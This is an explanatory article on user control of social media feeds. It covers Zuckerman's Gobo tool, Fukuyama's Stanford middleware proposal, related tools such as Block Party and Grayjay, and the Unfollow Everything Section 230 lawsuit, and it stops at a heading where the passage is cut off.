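# Ethan Zuckerman on user control of social media feeds: Gobo and middleware

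## What problem did Zuckerman and Fukuyama want to solve?

Ethan Zuckerman is an American media scholar who argues that people should be able to choose the software that filters and ranks what they see on social media. In 2017, he and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Gobo, a web tool that let people set their own filters on posts from Twitter and Facebook. Three years later, a Stanford University working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed something similar, called "middleware", as national policy. Zuckerman and Fukuyama wanted related software for different reasons, so success would mean something different for each.

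### How a feed is made

A feed is the stream of posts that a social media service shows a user. Hardly anyone could read everything that the people they follow post, so the service uses software called a ranking algorithm to decide which posts to show and in what order. The details differ between companies and change often, but the usual procedure is roughly as follows.

The software collects recent posts from the accounts the user follows and, on many services, strangers' posts that similar users liked. For each post, it estimates how likely the user is to click, like, reply or share, based on what that user and similar users did before. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.

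The weights can change the whole feed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cousin's holiday photo has a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while an angry post about an election has a 5% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a reply. If the company counts a like as 1 and a reply as 10, the photo scores 0.40 and the angry post 0.85, so the angry post comes first. If a reply counts as 2 instead, the photo comes first, by 0.32 to 0.21. Someone at the company chooses these weights. The user can't see the weights, the scores, or which posts ranked too low to appear.

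In 2017, when Zuckerman described Facebook's feed on his blog, Facebook already used thousands of factors to personalize it. The feed could show a post from several days ago but never show a newer one that the algorithm rated as uninteresting. Zuckerman cited research from the labs of Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios suggesting that even heavy Facebook users did not know an algorithm was choosing what they saw. Many had felt anxious when nobody responded to a post, not knowing that the algorithm had suppressed it.

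Outside programmers can change some of this if the company gives them access, usually through an API (application programming interface), the official channel through which outside software reads from a platform or acts on it. The company sets the API's terms and can restrict or close it. An aggregator is a program that shows posts from several platforms in one place. Middleware is third-party software that a user chooses in order to change how a platform works. It might reorder a feed, hide parts of it, or label posts. Gobo was both an aggregator and middleware, though Zuckerman did not use the word "middleware" when he announced it.

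### Zuckerman's diagnosis

Zuckerman worked at the MIT Media Lab from 2011 to 2020 and joined the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2021 as an associate professor of public policy, communication and information. He co-wrote the 2019 paper that describes Gobo, and the project moved to Amherst after he did.

Zuckerman began his 2017 argument by noting that smartphones and social networks had turned most people in the developed world into publishers, but nobody had more time to read. Newspapers and broadcasters used to do much of the sorting, and people picked one whose biases they knew, such as Fox News or NPR. Search engines then let people sort by their own interests. Social media was supposed to sort by what friends found important, but that stops working for someone with 500 or 1,500 friends, so Facebook used an algorithm to do the sorting.

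Zuckerman then interpreted several public complaints as complaints about filtering. Eli Pariser's "filter bubble" is the worry that software designed to give people what they want will cut them off from ideas that challenge them. False news spread because Facebook's algorithms could easily detect that a story was new and popular but had great trouble determining whether it was true. Prominent users such as the writer Lindy West had left Twitter, complaining that the company would neither remove serial abusers nor give their targets better tools for filtering them out. He also saw Congress's demand for action on Kremlin propaganda as a request for another filter.

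Zuckerman's best evidence came from advertising. Facebook and Twitter already offered advertisers powerful tools for targeting people by group. A company could pay to reach women of color between 40 and 60 in Seattle, but a user could not choose to read what those women had to say. Selecting an audience is different from selecting authors, but both require knowing who belongs to which group, and the platforms were already using that information to sell ads. Zuckerman attributed the gap to the platforms' business model, in which they tune their filters to keep people on the site so that they can sell their attention. He thought the platforms were unlikely to give users much more control unless something like a public-service platform emerged.

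In this argument, "filtering" can mean removing posts for everyone or only for one person. When Congress wants propaganda off Facebook, it wants the first kind. A slider on someone's feed can hide a harasser's posts from that person, but everyone else can still read them. Gobo offered only this personal kind of filtering. Zuckerman wrote that the real goal was to open a conversation about who gets to filter what people see.

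### Fukuyama's diagnosis

The Stanford group set out to write about antitrust, the law against monopolies, before it turned to feeds. The university's Program on Democracy and the Internet convened the group in January 2020 to study the power of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Apple, and published the *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* that November. According to CIPE's *Francis Fukuyama on the Future of Technology and Democracy*, Fukuyama's co-authors were Barak Richman, Ashish Goel, Roberta Katz, Doug Melamed and Marietje Schaake. In a transcript from Hendrix (2021), *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy*, Fukuyama told a panel in October 2021 that they dropped the antitrust approach once they decided that the biggest problem was political power, and that it came down to three companies: Google, Facebook and Twitter.

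They worried that a few firms can amplify or silence political voices on a scale no newspaper ever could. In *How to Save Democracy From Technology*, Fukuyama, Richman and Goel (2021) compared this power to a loaded weapon lying on a table. The people sitting across from it today will probably not pick it up, but somebody else might. They asked readers to imagine Rupert Murdoch in charge of Facebook. Anyone reading a *Wall Street Journal* editorial knows whose paper it is, but an owner of Facebook could adjust the ranking without anyone noticing. Users would also find it hard to leave because their friends are on Facebook, whereas a liberal who dislikes Fox can watch MSNBC instead.

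It follows that approving of the current management is beside the point. Fukuyama told ProMarket (2020) that people who liked Twitter's decision to flag President Trump's posts should consider that a conservative media empire might buy the company tomorrow. (Elon Musk bought it in October 2022.)

Fukuyama granted in the same interview that splitting Facebook and Google into twelve companies would solve the problem, but he thought nobody could do it. American antitrust law had come to focus chiefly on economic harm to consumers, and a case would take years. He also doubted that the pieces would stay small. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, so one of the "baby Facebooks", as he told Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2020), might reach the size of the original within a few years. This doubt is hard to reconcile with his view that a breakup would solve the problem.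 It is also the more serious objection, because it would hold even if the courts moved quickly.

Fukuyama had two objections to government control of content, one of principle and one of politics. He stated the objection of principle most bluntly in *The Future of Platform Power* (Fukuyama, 2021), where he wrote of "the illegitimacy of using either public or private power" to suppress toxic speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much false or hateful speech, so policy cannot aim to eliminate it.

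The political objection was that Americans would never agree on what counts as balance. The United States once had such a rule, the Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to present opposing views. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1969, Republicans attacked it relentlessly as biased against conservatives, and the Federal Communications Commission dropped it in 1987. Fukuyama thought Germany or Denmark could regulate the internet because people there trust the government and agree with each other more. Given the 1969 ruling, his case against balance rules rests mostly on politics and would weaken if the country became less divided, unlike his case against suppressing lawful speech.

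The group also rejected two milder remedies. One was to let people take their data to a rival service. Moving a name and an email address is easy, but the more valuable data is the record of likes, clicks and searches, which each platform keeps in its own form and which has no clear owner. The other was privacy law. Limits on future data collection would leave Google and Facebook with everything they already had, and might hurt new competitors more than it hurt them.

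In *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy*, Fukuyama (2021) proposed middleware, a layer of competing companies that would take over the curation of content from the dominant platforms. He wrote in the essay that he backed the idea because the alternatives seemed likely to be less effective, and that he was not sure it would work.

### What the Stanford group proposed

A user opening a Facebook or Google account would choose a middleware provider, much as people choose a web browser. Fact-checking is the simplest example. In 2020 Twitter was putting warnings on disputed claims about the election, and Fukuyama suspected that conservatives ignored the warnings because they thought Twitter was against them. Under the proposal, each user would decide whose warnings to see. The chosen service would work in the background and mark an article or a tweet as "misleading", "unverified" or "lacks context".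 Two people with different providers could see different labels on the same tweet, or only one of them might see a label.

Fukuyama, Richman and Goel also imagined services that would do more than label content. A journalism school could offer a filter that favored good reporting, and a county school board could offer one that put local issues first. The startup NewsGuard already had a product close to this idea, a browser plug-in that rated the credibility of more than 6,000 news and information sources. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Fukuyama calls it an example he would like to see more of.

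Versions of middleware differ in how much they let the provider do. In the heaviest version, the middleware takes over the whole screen, and the platform becomes a "dumb pipe" that supplies raw posts. In the lightest, the platform goes on ranking posts as before and the middleware adds labels. At the end of 2020 Fukuyama leaned towards something in between, with "knobs and dials" for the user to turn. He expected the platforms to fight the heavy version because it would wreck their business, and he thought the light one probably left them with a little too much power. By July 2021 he had concluded that only the lighter version was politically feasible, although by his earlier standard it fell somewhat short of solving the problem. The platforms would also keep the costly job of screening out pornography, graphic violence and criminal incitement.

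Even a light version of middleware would need government action. Congress would have to make the platforms open their APIs, and the group wanted the platforms to share advertising revenue with middleware companies because Fukuyama did not believe users would pay enough to support the business. A new specialized agency would write the technical rules and oversee the revenue sharing, and middleware providers would have to meet minimum standards of transparency and reliability. Fukuyama had some hope that the platforms would cooperate. Dick Costolo, a former chief executive of Twitter, had told the group that handing over decisions about political speech would be a godsend, since whatever Twitter decided angered half the country.

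Fukuyama accepted that conspiracy theorists would build their own providers. He hoped their material would then stay in a small corner of the internet, without a giant platform pushing it to tens of millions of people.

He acknowledged that all this was an outline of a concept. In December 2020 he told Chicago Booth Review that the group had not yet settled what middleware would look like, what powers it would have, who would fund it or how anyone would build it: "We don't have answers to any of this." By October 2021 the group had a prototype Chrome extension, but it still did not know whether a small company could use artificial intelligence to sort a platform's posts fast enough, or earn enough from doing so to stay in business.

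### Where the two diagnoses meet and part

Zuckerman and Fukuyama both object to social media companies ranking feeds to make money from advertising, using rules that users cannot inspect or replace. Neither expected the companies to give this up voluntarily.

But Zuckerman started from the person reading the feed, who might want to hear from strangers one day and relax with something funny the next. Fukuyama was concerned with the platform's owner, and shared the old constitutional worry about anyone holding that much power, however well they use it. In 2017 Zuckerman wrote that his team would throw a party if Facebook built Gobo's ideas into its own product. On Fukuyama's reasoning, that would do little to solve the problem, because Facebook would still own the sliders and a later owner could remove them or quietly change what they do.

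The difference also matters if good outside filters exist but only one user in a hundred uses them. That user has the control Zuckerman wanted people to have, but the other ninety-nine still get their political news in the order the platform prefers, so the platform keeps the power that worried Fukuyama. The economist Luigi Zingales raised a version of this problem with Fukuyama on the *Capitalisn't* podcast, saying that most people are lazy and stick with the default. Fukuyama replied by recalling the antitrust case over Microsoft's default browser, and added that the platforms would not open up without a change in the law.

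## How did Gobo work, and what did it show?

Gobo grew out of Zuckerman's conversations with Chelsea Barabas and Neha Narula about how people might publish online without depending on a few large companies. Those conversations also led to a report, *Back to the Future: The Decentralized Web*. At the Center for Civic Media, the MIT group that Zuckerman directed, Jasmin Rubinovitz then worked on Gobo's machine-learning filters, Alexis Hope designed the product, and Rahul Bhargava put the pieces together and got it online. The Knight Foundation, which funds journalism and media projects, supported the work. In the theater, a gobo is a metal sheet with shapes cut out of it, placed in front of a lamp to make the light look like sun through leaves or a window.

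The MIT Media Lab team called Gobo "an experiment, not a startup" on their project page, *Gobo*, and invited people to play with it and push against it. They didn't expect it to compete with Facebook. They wanted to start a conversation, which is hard to measure, so the evidence about Gobo comes mostly from its design, one small survey and what went wrong.

### How the first version worked

A new user linked a Twitter account and a Facebook account and picked the set of news publications closest to what they already read. After that, the procedure went like this:

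1. Gobo fetched recent posts from the accounts the user followed, through each platform's API.
2. It ran every post through a series of classifiers, programs that estimate some quality of a post, such as how rude or how serious it is.
3. It compared the results with the user's "rules", Gobo's name for its filters, which the user set with sliders and switches.
4. It displayed the feed. Posts that fell foul of a rule shrank to a strip with that rule's icon on it, and posts that Gobo had added from outside the user's network had a green bar.
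5. If the user clicked "Why am I seeing this?", the post flipped over like a card. The back explained how each rule had interpreted the post and why it was in the feed.

The user could also open a separate view of all the hidden posts, each labeled with the rule that hid it. Facebook and Twitter had no similar feature.

Most of the rules worked by "filtering out", or hiding posts that would otherwise appear. Bhargava, Chung and colleagues explained in *Gobo* (2019), a short conference paper, that the rudeness rule relied on Perspective, a Google tool that scores how toxic text is. Other rules covered seriousness, brands, and how widely a post had spread. A gender rule let the user adjust the balance of men and women in the feed, or click a button to mute all men.

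The politics rule instead added posts to the feed, which the team called "filtering in". In 2017 its slider ran from "my perspective" to "lots of perspectives", and moving it towards the second brought in stories from outlets the user probably didn't read. By 2019 the user could ask for accounts from the American left, right or center. The team took its lists of accounts from research on the 2016 election by Media Cloud, a project that collects and analyzes online news. Zuckerman co-authored that research.

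The developers designed the classifiers as modules so they could add a rule without rebuilding the system. By 2019 Gobo had eight rules, including one for news about the 2020 election. In March 2020 Anna Chung, a researcher and designer on the team, announced an update for people who wanted a break from coronavirus news. Users couldn't write their own rules, though the team planned to allow it.

### One post, two settings

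Suppose the user follows Maria, who tweets: "The council has closed our library again. What a bunch of clowns." Perspective scores the tweet's toxicity at 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tweet, the score and the cutoffs below are invented for illustration.

On Monday the user has the rudeness slider near the "more rude" end, where it hides only posts that score above 0.80, so Maria's tweet appears as normal. On Tuesday the user moves the slider until it hides posts that score above 0.50. The tweet shrinks to a strip with the rudeness icon, but the user can still open it.

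The score was 0.64 on both days. The user had moved the cutoff but could not change how Perspective scored the word "clowns" for rudeness. Now suppose another post, a nasty remark about somebody's weight, scores 0.60. The user would like to keep Maria's joke and hide the remark, but any cutoff low enough to hide the remark also hides the joke.

So Gobo gave people control over how much to filter, and rather less control over what counted as rude.

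### The 2019 survey

Gobo had over 7,000 registered users when Bhargava and colleagues published their paper. The team had surveyed all registered users about social media and Gobo, and 137 replied, or about 2% if all 7,000 had signed up when the survey went out. Most respondents had been on social media for at least six years.

Two researchers separately sorted the replies into control, transparency, explainability and an "other" category for less common issues. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.60, on a scale where 0 means they agreed no more often than chance would produce and 1 means they always agreed. If chance alone would have made them agree half the time, for example, 0.60 would mean they agreed 80% of the time. Bhargava and colleagues call this agreement good, but the two researchers still classified a fair number of replies differently, so the percentages are rough.

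About 65% of respondents' biggest complaints about their feeds concerned a lack of control. Respondents mostly said they came to Gobo to regain some control, and the researchers concluded that Gobo also gave them more explanation than they expected. One respondent said Gobo had made them "more reflective about what is showing up".

These people had all signed up for a tool with the slogan "Your social media. Your rules," so they were probably more likely than most users to want changes to social media. We therefore can't use the 65% figure to estimate how many ordinary Facebook users feel the same way. It does suggest that people who went looking for a tool like Gobo wanted roughly what its designers thought they wanted, which is useful to know about a prototype.

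"Control" also covered quite different wishes. One respondent hated how platforms "censor things" and had quit Pinterest over it. Gobo couldn't help with that, because a personal filter can't restore posts the platform has deleted.

The survey is weaker still as evidence that Gobo worked. It had no comparison group, and Bhargava and colleagues reported nothing about behavior, such as how often people moved the sliders, what they read afterwards, or whether they came back the following week. A better test would have randomly assigned people to a feed with working sliders or an ordinary one and recorded what both groups did. The researchers acknowledged that their survey population was limited and that the effects of the design needed more research.

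### What went wrong

Gobo's most obvious problem was speed. At launch, it generally showed tweets that were about three hours old. Zuckerman admitted that this delay made it a bad way to follow breaking news, though he thought it was a good way to see how algorithms shape a feed.

The Facebook problem was worse, because Facebook's feed had helped inspire the project. Facebook's API let Gobo read posts from public pages, such as a newspaper's, but not from a user's friends, so users couldn't filter their friends' posts. Two years later Bhargava and colleagues reported the same restriction. The MIT team could not have removed it through better programming without working around the API.

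For Gobo's first version, the team used off-the-shelf, open-source classifiers and had nothing like Facebook's billions of user sessions to learn from. Zuckerman warned users to expect mistakes, but pointed out that on Gobo they would at least be able to see them.

In *How Automated Tools Discriminate Against Black Language* (2019), Chung described finding that Gobo was filtering posts by women of color out of her feed. She was upset but not surprised. Zuckerman had wanted users to be able to seek out women of color, but his team's tool was hiding their posts from a user who was looking for them.

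Chung had worked on Gobo, so she knew that the rudeness filter depended on an outside classifier and had good reason to suspect it. Other users could also inspect their hidden posts, but they would have had to choose to look and then notice a pattern in who had written them. The 2019 paper, which Chung co-wrote, criticizes YouTube for hiding harmless LGBTQ videos in its "restricted mode", but it doesn't mention what she had found in Gobo ten months earlier.

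Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Google updated Perspective without version numbers or disclosure, and that the scores reflected one company's definition of toxicity. Such an update could have changed which posts Gobo hid even if the user hadn't moved the slider.

Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* by Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a standalone tool, and it is not offering help with migration. The original Gobo went offline years ago, so the closure doesn't affect its users, but anyone who wanted to revive the old code would need another way to score rudeness.

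### Did Facebook take the hint?

Facebook may have picked up one idea from Gobo. Zuckerman and Brickman (2024) recall in *Improving Social Media with Middleware* that an early version of Gobo showed users why a post was in their feed, and that Facebook introduced a similar feature within a month of the tool's public release.

They think Facebook is "very unlikely" to have copied it. They guess that people inside Facebook were already arguing about such a feature, and that seeing a working version may have swayed the argument. That is plausible, but they offer the story only as an anecdote. They don't name the Facebook feature, date the two releases or cite anyone from Facebook. If Facebook had already been planning the feature for months, it might well have released it in the same month without Gobo.

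Even if the guess is right, Facebook adopted the explanation but not the sliders. Knowing why a post appears may be useful, but it doesn't let users change the ranking.

### Gobo 2.0 and its lenses

At Amherst, Zuckerman led a new lab, the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure. In February 2022 the lab announced that Gobo would go offline while it moved there from MIT. The lab conceded that the old version had been "slow and sometimes hard to use" and said the new one would have a different architecture.

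Spencer Lane, a doctoral student who had become Gobo's lead developer, published the plan that November in the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *Gobo 2.0* (2022). Elon Musk had just bought Twitter, and many users were trying Mastodon, a similar network of independently run servers. Lane argued that people didn't want to abandon their contacts on Twitter or check a separate app for every network. The new Gobo would let them read several networks and post to them from one place. The first Gobo, which Lane described as "essentially an interesting tech demo", had only been for reading.

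He also proposed to replace the rules with "lenses". A lens is a set of instructions for which sources to include, which keywords to promote or remove, and which scoring services to use. Lenses could sort posts as well as hide them, so they could do more of what a platform's ranking algorithm does. The user would select several, and Gobo would combine them into one feed. Lane's examples included "politics", "no politics", "professional news" and "cute animals". He didn't explain what would happen when two lenses conflicted, for example if "no politics" removed a post that "cute animals" promoted.

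The scoring services were the bigger change because any outside group could now run one. In the first version, the MIT team had picked the classifiers. Gobo would send a service a post and get back a score for the lens to use. As a demonstration, the lab was building Gobo Doggo to estimate how likely a post was to contain a cute animal. Lane thought other services could check facts, rate the quality of news or provide parental controls.

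This was much closer to what Fukuyama's group had in mind than the first Gobo was, because users could choose between competing services. It would also have offered a way around the problem Chung ran into, since someone who distrusted one company's idea of rudeness could switch to another service, provided somebody had built a better one. Lane wanted users to be able to audit both the lenses and the services, which would have given them some way to tell which was better.

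### From filtering to posting

Lane hoped to release a beta version within two or three months. Fifteen months later, in February 2024, Gobo was in private beta. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *Notifications come to Gobo and an important Reimagining episode* reported that the lab had added notifications, one of the features testers had requested most. Zuckerman's colleague Chand Rajendra-Nicolucci, who worked on Gobo, wrote that users could now read, post, react and see their notifications for Mastodon, Reddit and Bluesky, a newer rival to Twitter. Twitter was not on his list, probably because Musk had sharply raised the price of access to its API.

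Gobo launched more widely in June 2025 at FediForum, an online conference for people who build open social networks. David Harper gave a six-minute demonstration, which FediForum (2025) listed as an overview of Gobo's "cross-posting functionality". Cross-posting means writing something once and publishing it on several networks. The networks have different length limits, and the newsletter Fediverse Report liked that Gobo let people choose a different cutoff point for each one. The newsletter's write-up doesn't mention filters or lenses.

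Others at the conference showed the kind of tool Gobo used to be known for. Davide Eynard demonstrated Build Your Own Timeline Algorithm, a program that groups the posts in a Mastodon timeline by topic and that people can run and customize themselves. In 2017, Zuckerman had hoped that Gobo would one day run entirely in the user's browser, so that his team would not centrally control what people saw.

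Gobo may still have its filters, since a short demonstration of one function can leave out the rest. In April 2026 the lab's project list, the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *Software*, still described Gobo as a client that gathers a user's feeds and "filters them however you wish". But the page is undated, and the description may be old.

It is also unclear who runs Gobo now. Zuckerman and Brickman call it the aggregator "our lab has developed over the past eight years" in an article that appeared online in December 2025, in a journal issue dated September 2024. But Rajendra-Nicolucci's Bluesky profile lists Gobo and DashKite as his current affiliations and the Massachusetts lab as a former one. DashKite is a small software company that was selling a tool for previewing links, according to the newsletter DashKite (2021). The profile suggests that Gobo may have left the university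 along with some of the people who built it. It is uncertain whether Gobo was still filtering anyone's feed, or running at all, in late 2026.

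## What is Zuckerman's case for middleware, and what would the law have to allow?

Gobo could show only what each platform's API released. In their article on middleware, Zuckerman and Isaac Brickman argue that the law should require platforms to let outside software do more. The article drew on research for the senior honors thesis of Brickman, then a recent graduate of the University of Massachusetts Amherst (Zuckerman, 2026, *Recent Writing, as of March 2026*).

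### Why leaving and complaining don't work

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in 1970 that unhappy customers can leave, which he called "exit", or complain, which he called "voice". Zuckerman and Brickman think neither works well on Facebook. People who leave can take a copy of everything they posted, but they can't take their friends. Complaints carry little weight because users don't pay. Zuckerman, a recovering alcoholic, once complained to Twitter that it was showing him liquor ads he couldn't block. Its revenue team promised to look into a way to block them, but nothing came of it.

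A government can force a platform to change, but one rule for everyone will help some users and hurt others. A time limit might help a teenager who can't stop scrolling but isolate another whose only supportive community is online. Zuckerman and Brickman take a harder example from the researcher danah boyd, who studied the proposed Kids Online Safety Act. Giving parents more control over their children's accounts also gives abusive parents more control. Rules about content also raise First Amendment problems.

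With middleware, only people who want the time limit have to install it. This is a good answer when people choose the tool for themselves. It doesn't answer boyd's example, because a parental filter is also middleware, and the parent chooses it for the child.

### A feature request with teeth

Tracy Chou, a software developer who campaigned for women in her industry, received a lot of abuse on Twitter. She could block someone who sent her a death threat, but she had no easy way to block everyone who liked or retweeted it. In 2018 she released Block Party, which did this through Twitter's API and also let people use lists of known harassers.

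Zuckerman and Brickman call middleware like this "a feature request with teeth". If Chou had only asked Twitter for better blocking, Twitter could have ignored her. With Block Party, users got the feature immediately, and Twitter could see how many of them wanted it. Twitter could then have built mass blocking into its own service. That might have put Block Party out of business, but users would have kept the feature. Platforms do sometimes add their own controls. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* that in June 2026 Instagram extended a feature that lets people choose the topics they see to its main feed. There is no evidence that middleware prompted the change.

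Twitter instead raised the price of API access under Musk. Block Party then gave up mass blocking and became a tool that checks people's privacy settings. Chou's request was effective only while Twitter sold her access at a price she could afford.

A developer in that position can carry on without permission. The writer Cory Doctorow calls this adversarial interoperability, which means making software work with a platform without the platform's consent. Apple did it when it built office programs that could open Microsoft's files. Facebook did it to MySpace by letting Facebook users message their friends on MySpace, which made it easier to switch. Block Party could have used scripts to operate Twitter's website instead of using the API, but it would have risked a lawsuit, and Twitter could have broken the tool by changing the site.

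### How his case differs from Fukuyama's

Zuckerman and Fukuyama both want people to be able to choose who ranks or labels their posts. Zuckerman and Brickman admire Tournesol, a research project that comes close to the Stanford proposal. Volunteers compare YouTube videos on Tournesol's website, an algorithm turns their judgments into recommendations, and a browser extension displays them on YouTube.

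But Zuckerman uses the word "middleware" much more broadly than this. Fukuyama's group defined it as software "appended" to a platform to shape feeds. In the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *A Taxonomy of Middleware*, Brickman objected that some tools take features away. He proposed counting any third-party product that uses a platform's data to offer something the platform doesn't offer by default. That includes Redact, which deletes a person's old posts; Sprinklr, which helps companies with marketing and customer service; and Reports+, which promises to show Instagram users who has viewed their profile.

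Because they define middleware widely, Zuckerman and Brickman can treat it as something people already use, whereas Fukuyama's group could only outline it. However, most of their examples are weak evidence for the Stanford idea. Businesses pay Sprinklr for marketing data, but that is little evidence that anyone would pay for a better feed. Tournesol, the closest match, has no revenue beyond donations. Unlike Fukuyama, Zuckerman and Brickman expect developers to charge for their tools, and think a popular enough feature could support a business.

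Zuckerman and Brickman also expect less of middleware than Fukuyama did. He wanted it to reduce the platforms' political power, and told Stanford HAI that big companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide what to amplify or suppress. Zuckerman and Brickman share that worry, and mention Musk's use of his own account to promote supporters of the far-right party Alternative for Germany. But they present middleware as one imperfect reform alongside regulation and changes by the platforms. On that view, Block Party was worth having even if it didn't reduce Musk's power.

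### Who gains and who loses

Zuckerman and Brickman don't think platforms should have to allow every tool. They propose a stakeholder analysis, listing everyone a tool affects and working out whether each group gains or loses. They apply it to Block Party as it was before the price rise, and to Grayjay, an app from the software company FUTO that gathers videos from eight platforms into one feed and blocks YouTube's ads.

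| Group | Block Party | Grayjay |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the tool | Gain: less harassment | Gain: videos without ads |
| The platform | Gains: learns who the troublemakers are | Loses advertising revenue |
| Advertisers | Probably gain: fewer ads next to abuse | Lose viewers |
| Video creators | Not applicable | Mostly lose: no share of ad revenue |
| Other users | May gain if harassers give up | Not considered |
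| Harassers | Lose part of their audience | Not applicable |

Block Party may be a harder case than it looks, because the analysis leaves out people it blocked by mistake. It would block someone who retweeted a threat in order to condemn it, along with the people who enjoyed the threat. Losing one reader this way is a small harm, but the harm would be bigger if thousands of people used the same blocklist, and Zuckerman and Brickman would like shared blocklists to be common.

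Grayjay is a much harder case. YouTube's lawyers sent two cease-and-desist letters accusing it of violating the API's terms, and Grayjay replied that it doesn't use the API. It probably gets the videos' details by screen scraping, which means reading them off YouTube's web pages. Grayjay's founders dislike advertising as a way to pay for creative work and prefer subscriptions. Zuckerman and Brickman call this reasoning faulty, because most creators depend on YouTube now and can't live on subscriptions that may never come. They want policymakers to be skeptical of any tool that uses creators' work without consent.

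Yet ad blockers also cost publishers money without their consent, and Zuckerman and Brickman cite German rulings in favor of ad blocking as a sign that the law might protect middleware too. They admit that the boundaries are unclear. Somebody still has to decide how much lost income for creators is acceptable in return for what viewers gain, and the table can't resolve that.

### The conditions

Zuckerman and Brickman want policymakers to establish three things:

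- **Affordable access.** Platforms above a certain size would have to maintain an API and charge a reasonable multiple of what each operation costs them. If deleting an account costs the platform $0.0001, it couldn't charge a developer $1, which is 10,000 times as much. They don't say what multiple would be reasonable.
- **Complete access.** Users could get every post they are entitled to see, including those the ranking algorithm left out.
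- **Protected uses.** The law would recognize the value of tools for privacy, for blind or deaf users, and for control over recommendations, and weigh it against any revenue the platform lost.

Complete access would have fixed Gobo's trouble with Facebook, but it would again let outside companies collect data about users' friends. A user may be entitled to read a friend's post, but the friend hasn't agreed to let the user's middleware company keep a copy. Facebook sharply restricted what outside developers could get after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which the data scientist Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz and Facebook's API to collect information on 87 million people, most of whom had never taken the quiz. Zuckerman and Brickman call Facebook's caution understandable, but none of their three conditions addresses the friend's consent.

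That would presumably fall to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency they want to oversee middleware. The FTC can already act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it substantially harms consumers, they can't avoid the harm, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. If the FTC investigated Grayjay, for instance, and decided that the benefits to viewers outweigh the damage to creators, it would close the investigation. If it decided the opposite, it could seek a settlement or file a complaint, and Grayjay might have to change, pay YouTube or shut down.

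Using the FTC would be simpler than creating the new agency that Fukuyama's group wanted. But an investigation would normally come after a tool was on the market, and Zuckerman and Brickman say that investors avoid middleware because they can't tell whether it will survive legal challenges. A clear list of protected uses would reassure investors more than the prospect of an FTC investigation. Relying on the FTC is also politically risky, because the president appoints its commissioners and could choose people who would be lenient with a friendly platform.

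### Unfollow Everything

Zuckerman had already tried to get some of this protection under a 1996 law. The case began with Louis Barclay, a British developer who in 2020 spent days unfollowing every friend, group and page he followed on Facebook. Unfollowing someone removes their posts from the feed, but the two people remain friends and can still visit each other's profiles. Once he had finished, his feed was empty and he used Facebook far less. He called the effect "near-miraculous" and wrote a browser extension, Unfollow Everything, that automated the process for other people. Thousands downloaded it, and academics at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland began using it to study how the feed affected people's time and happiness.

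In July 2021 Facebook's lawyers told Barclay to take the tool down and gave him 48 hours to respond. The company banned him from Facebook and Instagram for life and demanded that he never again make a tool that interacted with either. Fortune (2024) reported that he complied because he feared a lawsuit. In a second letter, the company offered him a chance to get his accounts back if he signed an agreement with a penalty of at least $30,000 for breaking it. He didn't sign. These details come from Zuckerman's complaint, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ethan Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), which attached redacted copies of both letters.

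Zuckerman wanted to build a new version, Unfollow Everything 2.0. It would fetch the list of accounts the user followed, save an encrypted copy on the user's computer, and send Facebook requests to unfollow them one by one, spaced out to avoid burdening its servers. Users could reverse the process at any time. Those who volunteered for a study would have the feed off one week and on the next, while the tool recorded how long they spent on Facebook and how many accounts they saw posts from. Zuckerman predicted that without the feed people would spend less time on Facebook, feel more in control and be no less satisfied, but would see posts from fewer friends. This would have been a much better test than the 2019 Gobo survey, because it would have compared each person's behavior with and without the feed.

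On May 1, 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, on Zuckerman's behalf. He had not yet built the tool, and the Institute asked a federal court in California to declare that he could release it without legal liability.

### The Section 230 argument

Section 230 is best known for shielding platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Section 230(c)(2)(B) also shields people who provide "the technical means to restrict access" to material that they or their users find objectionable. Zuckerman's lawyers argued that people who installed his tool would find the feed, or the order of its posts, objectionable, and that the tool would restrict their access to it. If they were right, Meta couldn't successfully sue him for breach of contract or under federal and California laws against computer misuse.

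His lawyers also argued, as a fallback, that the tool wouldn't break Facebook's terms, because its users would be logged in to Facebook and Zuckerman would not. If the terms did forbid the tool, they said, the court should refuse to enforce them because public policy favors user control. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and two other civil liberties groups supported him. In their *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), they argued from the law's text and history that Congress had meant to protect such tools.

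Meta asked the court to dismiss the case on July 15, 2024, arguing mainly that the dispute was premature. Its lawyers wrote that the tool "does not yet exist", according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Judge To Toss Professor's Suit Over New Research Tool*. They added that Facebook's terms prohibit automated data collection and that Section 230 doesn't release anyone from a contract. They also claimed that unfollowing restricts the "availability" of posts, not "access" to them.

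Techdirt's *Meta Tells Court Section 230 Shouldn't Empower Users And Third Party Apps* (2024) dismissed that last distinction as meaningless. Meta's argument had some basis, since Zuckerman's own lawyers had stressed that people could still read an unfollowed friend's posts on the friend's profile. But it would be odd to say that a spam filter doesn't filter anything just because it usually leaves messages in a folder where the user can open them.

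### The dismissal

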